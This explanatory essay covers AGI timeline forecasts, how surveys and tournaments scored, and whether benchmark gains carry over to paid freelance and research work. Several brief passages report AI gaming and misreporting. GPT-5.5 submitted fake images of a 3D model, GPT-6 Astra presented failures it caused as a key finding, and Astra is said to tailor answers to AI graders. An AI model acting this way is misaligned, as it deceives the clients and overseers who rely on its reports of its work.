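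The 2023 survey also included a question about something close to the distance to AGI. Respondents estimated how much of the gap to human-level performance in their own research area had closed since they began working in it. If a fifth of the gap had closed in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median projection made this way was 19 years. Direct forecasts were similar for all tasks, at 24 years, but 93 years for all occupations.

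Changes in the forecasts over time are also hard to interpret as measurements of distance. From 2016 to 2022, the expected wait for all tasks fell from 45 years to 37, roughly matching the time that had passed. It then fell by another 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out in between, and its release probably changed what researchers believed more than it changed the real distance. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), shows no sign that researchers expected the change. It found a 50% chance by 2060, and a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although that shift wasn't statistically significant.

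### Dates from 2025 and 2026

A newer panel used a definition closer to the usual meaning of AGI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

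In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Once we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

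Demis Hassabis expects AGI much sooner, and he has been moving his forecast earlier. In December 2025 he predicted it in five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or possibly earlier. In an October interview quoted by Tom's Guide, he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and gave 2028 or 2029.

Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives, but a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. If Hassabis could foresee that next year's evidence would bring his date forward, he should bring it forward now. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that the earlier dates were too cautious, unless his standard has also changed. His date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap, because his standard is stricter and requires every cognitive ability that people have.

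Nobody can check Hassabis's dates before 2028, but some other leaders made forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk predicted chatbots smarter than humans, Sam Altman predicted fully autonomous AI workers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of all software code. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). "Smarter than humans" is too vague to check properly, but people could measure the share of code that AI writes.

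Forecasts have also reversed direction within a year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that forecasts of the time to AGI grew much shorter in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year until they were longer than before those models came out. AI systems didn't get worse in those months, so forecasts lengthened because people changed their minds about what the remaining work would involve.

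### Scoring the olympiad forecast

Milestones are easier to grade because many have already come due. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

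A Brier score shows how far a probability was from what happened. For a single event,

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident mistake scores 1. The superforecasters' score for the gold medal is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. If AI had failed to win gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

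A single bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is poor. A forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. If exactly one does, the average Brier score is about 0.02, which is very good, even though the score for that event is 0.95.

The stronger evidence is that AI also beat expectations on three benchmarks in the same tournament:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
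|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because general progress in language models raised all four results together. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500.

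Both groups also overestimated some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals from both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

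### The milestones on the 2016 list

Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey included 32 milestones, and some of the ones that respondents put furthest away came decades early.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Hadn't happened by 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Researchers still placed it in the future in 2023 |
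| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | About 2020 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT, around the end of 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable new theorems | 2059 | 2026, on problems that people had chosen |

Survey respondents expected AI to take three years to reach the milestone for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, and more than forty to reach the one for research mathematics. *Atari early* reports that the Atari milestone was reached earlier than forecast, but that nobody had yet reached the Angry Birds milestone.

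The 2023 respondents also got part of the order wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. They put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem without further human input, but an OpenAI model solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, three years later.

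A few striking cases can misrepresent a whole list, however. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones as of February 2023. He judged that researchers had expected about nine to have happened by then, and that ten had. The researchers' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything and about 0.33 for guessing randomly.

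When Levermore also made every forecast date 1.5 times closer or further away, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27, and when he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, it worsened to 0.31. So in the short run, researchers had some idea of both the overall pace and which tasks would come first. Their errors partly cancelled out, because writing and coding came faster than forecast, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

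Forecasts in the 2022 survey may have been less accurate. In the replies to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of Levermore's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complains that the 2022 respondents predicted it would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached.

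The evidence that physical tasks come late is thinner. It includes the laundry forecast, Levermore's judgement about robotics, and changes in researchers' expectations. Between 2016 and the later surveys, researchers' dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants moved later, while their date for automating AI researchers moved earlier. Moving a date later suggests that progress had disappointed people, but the new date is still a forecast and could also be wrong.

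### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%, roughly the score they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

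The same thing has happened to more recent panels. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a benchmark of hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets might be harder.

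In the April and May 2026 survey, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. The same experts expected eight hours by 2030. If 80% horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR later found for 50% horizons, they would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

But benchmark forecasts aren't always too low. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes:

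| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
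| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. These forecasters had advantages over those in the 2022 tournament. They were predicting only a year ahead and knew about reasoning models. Some answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They also followed AI closely enough to volunteer, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

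The forecasters' largest error was about revenue. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was already out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and "AI 2027"

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third among the 421, though she overestimated most of the benchmark scores. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon on record was just under five hours, she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she thought the result would probably fall between 15 and about 40 hours.

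METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, after a correction, was about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative, and she now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. She had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which turns five hours into 20 in a year. In 2025, horizons had doubled about every three and a half months, which turns five hours into 54 in a year.

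METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to her January median and far below her February guess. METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then, so neither forecast can be scored precisely. Still, her first forecast held up better than she expected, and she may have revised it too much in response to one impressive but very uncertain result.

Mathematics surprised her more. In January she listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By autumn AI systems had solved problems far more important than those in most such papers. She had expected about one item in five to be wrong, so this miss doesn't discredit the list.

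In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a forecast written as a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, while most of the events it described were on schedule. That is a creditable result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, although the group was grading its own work and had some room to be generous. The later, more dramatic predictions can't be graded yet.

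Before "AI 2027", its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar year-by-year account in 2021, covering 2022 to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* reviews it with him and finds both hits and misses. One hit was his prediction of "bureaucracies", which anticipated the harnesses that now make models work as agents. The earlier record is a reason to take "AI 2027" seriously, but it also helped draw attention to him. Someone whose 2021 forecasts had failed would have had far fewer readers in 2025.

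### How wording decides outcomes

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, as Grace and colleagues report. A site like this needs written criteria so that it can eventually declare an answer. One of its best-known questions asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
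- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- beat 75% of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play, well enough to explore all 24 rooms

These looked like sensible signs of generality in 2020, when the question opened. In 2023, GPT-4 scored higher than nearly 90% of test-takers in SAT mathematics. But companies train models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reader could say that no leading model meets the third condition. The Loebner contest ended without awarding the silver medal, so somebody has to judge which modern Turing tests are equivalent. A model that can master unfamiliar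 games doesn't meet the fourth condition until someone tests it on Montezuma's Revenge. The question could therefore resolve years after a model has the required abilities, or its resolution could depend on how the site's staff prefer to read the conditions.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet that covers ten tasks for AI and runs to the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to the list in September 2026 when he disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

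Seven of the tasks are demanding but fairly ordinary. They include following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning written proofs into a form computers can check. The other three are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help.

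Brundage needs at least one of the prize-level tasks to win, because a system that could do all seven ordinary tasks would still be one short. The proofs of 2026 look like his best chance, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. A judge would have to decide whether settling the Riemann hypothesis is a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and whether Levent Alpöge's part in it counts as "little" human help. Those two judgements could decide the bet even if both men agreed about everything AI had done.

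Wording matters for narrow milestones too. The StarCraft milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey requires an AI to beat the best human players at least half the time, using only video of the screen. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players, but it didn't beat the best players that often, and it received information directly from the game. Newspapers could fairly report that AI had mastered StarCraft, even though AlphaStar hadn't met the survey's milestone.

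Another way to settle a question is to name a judge. The 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question depends on the judgment of a majority of its own panel. Both questions will have clear answers, but only about what certain people think, and the September 2026 claims showed how far informed people can differ over a single model.

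### What the open questions hide

Assuming AGI still hasn't arrived, the only AGI forecasts that can be graded as wrong are those for years that have already passed, and all of them were too early, however good the forecasters were. No forecast can turn out too late until AGI arrives. The many failed forecasts from Simon onwards are a good reason to distrust confident near dates, but they can't show whether people who say 2050 are too cautious.

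Milestones with distant dates have the opposite problem. By 2026, a forecast of 2050 can only have been proved wrong by the milestone happening early. Suppose researchers give each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2046, and these odds are right. About two milestones will happen by 2026, roughly 20 years before their median dates. Someone who looked only at those two would conclude that the researchers were far too cautious.

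The Putnam, theorem and olympiad medal forecasts belong to this group. The tournament asked for the year of the first olympiad gold, so the question would still be open if AI had not won so early. Levermore's method avoids the problem by fixing a date and counting every milestone, reached or not. The MATH and MMLU forecasts also avoid it, because they were about scores on set dates. Those forecasts were much too low in both contests, so the finding that forecasters underestimated language models in the early 2020s is solid.

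But it applies to a particular kind of target, because people tend to write forecasting questions about benchmarks on which AI scores badly and could soon improve. Companies then work hard to raise those scores, whereas nobody has spent comparable sums on AI that plays Angry Birds. Forecasters may have misjudged the effort that would go into each task as much as its difficulty.

A good record on milestones also doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who predicted 2025's benchmark results gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI found that, of these forecasters, those who expected it after 2030 had predicted the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risks, including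 the risk from AI.

Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI. In 2025, Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", had a median forecast of around 2031 for AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to how much each thinks benchmark progress counts as progress towards AGI.

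## Whether higher scores carry over to real work

A score can measure the distance to AGI only if gains on it bring matching gains outside the test. A learner driver who memorises the answers to the theory exam can go from 60% to 95% without getting better at parking. Anyone who used that score to measure driving ability would wrongly conclude that the learner was almost ready to drive.

Researchers can check whether AI has the same problem by giving it work that clients and employers pay for and having people judge the results.

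### Real freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the longest took over 100. The median price was $200, and a few projects cost more than $10,000.

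An AI agent gets the brief and the input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so the evaluators judge each piece of work as a whole. The evaluators agree more than 94% of the time.

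When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. With this many projects, chance alone could move the leader's score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain its lead, but the order of the next two models isn't established.

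The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, says the rate doubles every three months. This fits the first and latest figures, but a rate of 41.3% can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%.

### What the rise to 41.3% includes

AI systems can do much more paid work than they could a year earlier, but some of the gain comes from the harness. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, describes a second agent that acts as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back until it passes or the budget runs out. Claude Fable 5, which scored about 16%, could spend up to $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. Customers can use such a harness too, so the gain is useful to them, but the rise in scores is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

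The 41.3% score applies only to the projects tested, so it does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to people and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of a freelancer's skill goes into finding out what a client wants, but each project's brief already contains everything the agent needs.

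The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 design, so the share of projects completed can differ greatly from the share of total value. In the extreme case where all 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed came from the cheaper half, they would be worth at most $19,800, or about 14% of the total value.

Human performance on the index may be below 100%, because a second freelancer given the same brief and no chance to ask questions would probably fail to match the first on some projects.

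Agents do best at audio, images, reports and finding data. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. They also often fail at programming projects. According to 新智元, a project's length poorly predicts whether AI will fail at it, although task length predicts difficulty fairly well on METR's software tasks.

The index also shows why human judges matter. The Center for AI Safety tested AI judges that it had calibrated on older models. The judges ranked the new models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model.

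### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

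Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have earned their marks on the easier items. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experiment can meet many of its requirements and still be misleading because of a mistake like this.

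Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI, Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would, so whether a model meets the standard depends partly on which people set it.

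The choice of tasks makes the result look worse for AI than it otherwise would. Before the October test, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but if Epoch drops every task a model masters, the number of mastered tasks will stay at zero, as with the AI effect.

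The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also rests on only 11 tasks. If the gap typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the margin of error would be about 13 points. With a variation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20, which is larger than the gap itself, so it would be unclear which model is better.

Astra leads on other tests of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments. The comparison isn't quite even, since Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also rank Astra first, on 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance, but find it weak at software engineering.

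The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests one reason for such disagreements. In his view, Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and it is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly. Models also rank differently on different jobs, as they do on different benchmarks, so a score can't carry over equally well to all real work.

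### Code that passes the tests

Automatic checks can miss faults that matter to the people who use the work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. Many did the main job correctly but had too few tests, broke the formatting rules or were poorly written.

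The sample was small. Seven failures in a row, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. Nearly finished code can also save a developer time. But someone who saw only the 38% would have greatly overestimated how much finished work the model could deliver.

Newer models are much better at programming, but the problem remains. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can still need substantial correction. Success also varies widely by task. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Benchmark scores have risen especially fast in programming, so a strong coding score is a poor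 guide to how well agents do this last kind of work.

### Developers who thought they were faster

AI could save time even if people have to repair its work. METR tested this in a trial from February to June 2025, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought they had worked faster with AI (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), and estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time.

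The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but much weaker evidence about how much it helps programmers in general, because these developers already knew their projects and so had less to gain from a tool that could explain the code.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing, but concluded in February 2026 that the trial's data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do even some of their tasks without AI. Time also became harder to record because some developers ran several agents at once.

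These refusals probably make AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose AI saves ten developers 40% of their time and another ten none, for an average of 20%. If eight of the first ten refuse to take part, the average for the remaining 12 falls to about 7%.

TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer it helped most. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The refusals show that developers value the tools, but given the first trial's results, that isn't a reliable measure of the time saved.

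Another approach is to count output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can produce, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one standard economic formula, if code counts for half of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The assumption about quality is a large one, because agents can easily write more lines than a job needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

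### Why a benchmark may not predict work

Some of these gaps come from how researchers build benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to assess how well the benchmarks in them establish construct validity.

One reason higher scores may not carry over to real work is that a benchmark's target can be vague. If a benchmark is meant to measure "reasoning" but doesn't define it, nobody can say which tasks it should include or what a high score should predict. A model might be good at logic puzzles but poor at spotting inconsistencies in a client's figures, and both count as reasoning in ordinary speech.

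A different problem is that researchers often choose test questions for convenience, because the questions already exist or software can mark them. An exam that bans calculators, for instance, tends to have easy numbers, so a model's score on it may not show how well the model handles awkward ones. Naam argues that AI benchmarks lean towards clear-cut tasks because the answers have to be marked mechanically. The tests of real work also use convenient samples. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that a web page could display, and Epoch used jobs from one research organisation.

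Without uncertainty estimates, small differences in scores look meaningful. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, the margin of error on the difference is almost 11 points, so the second model may be no better. A ranking without error bars still puts it first.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities agree less. The benchmarks that Epoch AI compared pass the first check fairly well but only narrowly pass the second, because their scores agree nearly as closely between categories as within them.

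### A delay or a different ability

One reading of the evidence is that benchmark scores lead real work by a delay, and that the delay is shrinking. Models first succeed on clean, well-specified tasks, and later ones manage the messier versions. The Remote Labor Index gives this reading some support, because models with higher ECI scores have generally completed more projects:

| Model | ECI score | Automation rate |
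|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | about 16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 17.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | above 166 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | above 166 | 21.3% |

In October, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 tied for the top score on the ECI, and Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 tied at a lower score. The two models in each pair are also within a point of each other on the Remote Labor Index. This agreement is impressive given how different the tests' tasks and judges are, although the harnesses, the budgets and Epoch's method of calculating the ECI all changed over time.

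Equal gains in score don't bring equal gains in real work, however. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post contrasted GPT-5's 1.7% on paid projects with its 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test. A model can improve for a long time before its work is good enough for a client, then pass that point on many projects at once. So even a score that predicts performance on real work may be a poor guide to how much of that work models still can't do.

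The other reading is that benchmarks and real work depend on partly different abilities. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Scores could then rise faster than judgement improves. The 17-point gap Epoch reported between two models with nearly equal ECI scores fits this reading, if the gap is not due to chance.

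OpenAI's internal results allow a rough estimate of the delay. In March 2026 the agents' horizon was about 50 minutes, which the best model on METR's chart had reached a year earlier. By that October their horizon was a little over two hours, which the best model on the chart had reached by August 2025, about 14 months before. By this estimate the delay is a year or slightly more, and it isn't shrinking.

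Extending the same two curves to shorter tasks puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The October figure matches the one Naam calculates for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes, and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. An employer who needs reliability would see less progress than METR's 50% chart suggests.

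The evidence so far partly supports both readings. Large differences in score carry over to real work, since nobody would expect GPT-5 to complete as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2. Small differences don't reliably carry over, and how long real work takes to catch up with scores depends on the job and on how often the work has to be right. The best evidence that real work is catching up is the jump from about 21% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but that rests on a single model.

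Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the freelance projects with the same harness and budget would help separate the readings. It roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so if performance on real work trails scores by the same delay for every model, it should complete about 41% of the projects. A result close to its predecessor's 20.8% would suggest that the ECI doesn't measure an ability that clients pay for. Epoch could also keep every task in its test, including those that models have mastered, and check whether models from different companies follow the same curve on the test as their ECI scores rise.

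A new trial could compare how quickly developers work with this year's model and with last year's. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer developers would refuse to take part. If the newer model scored much higher on benchmarks but saved no more time, the gains would not be carrying over to that work.
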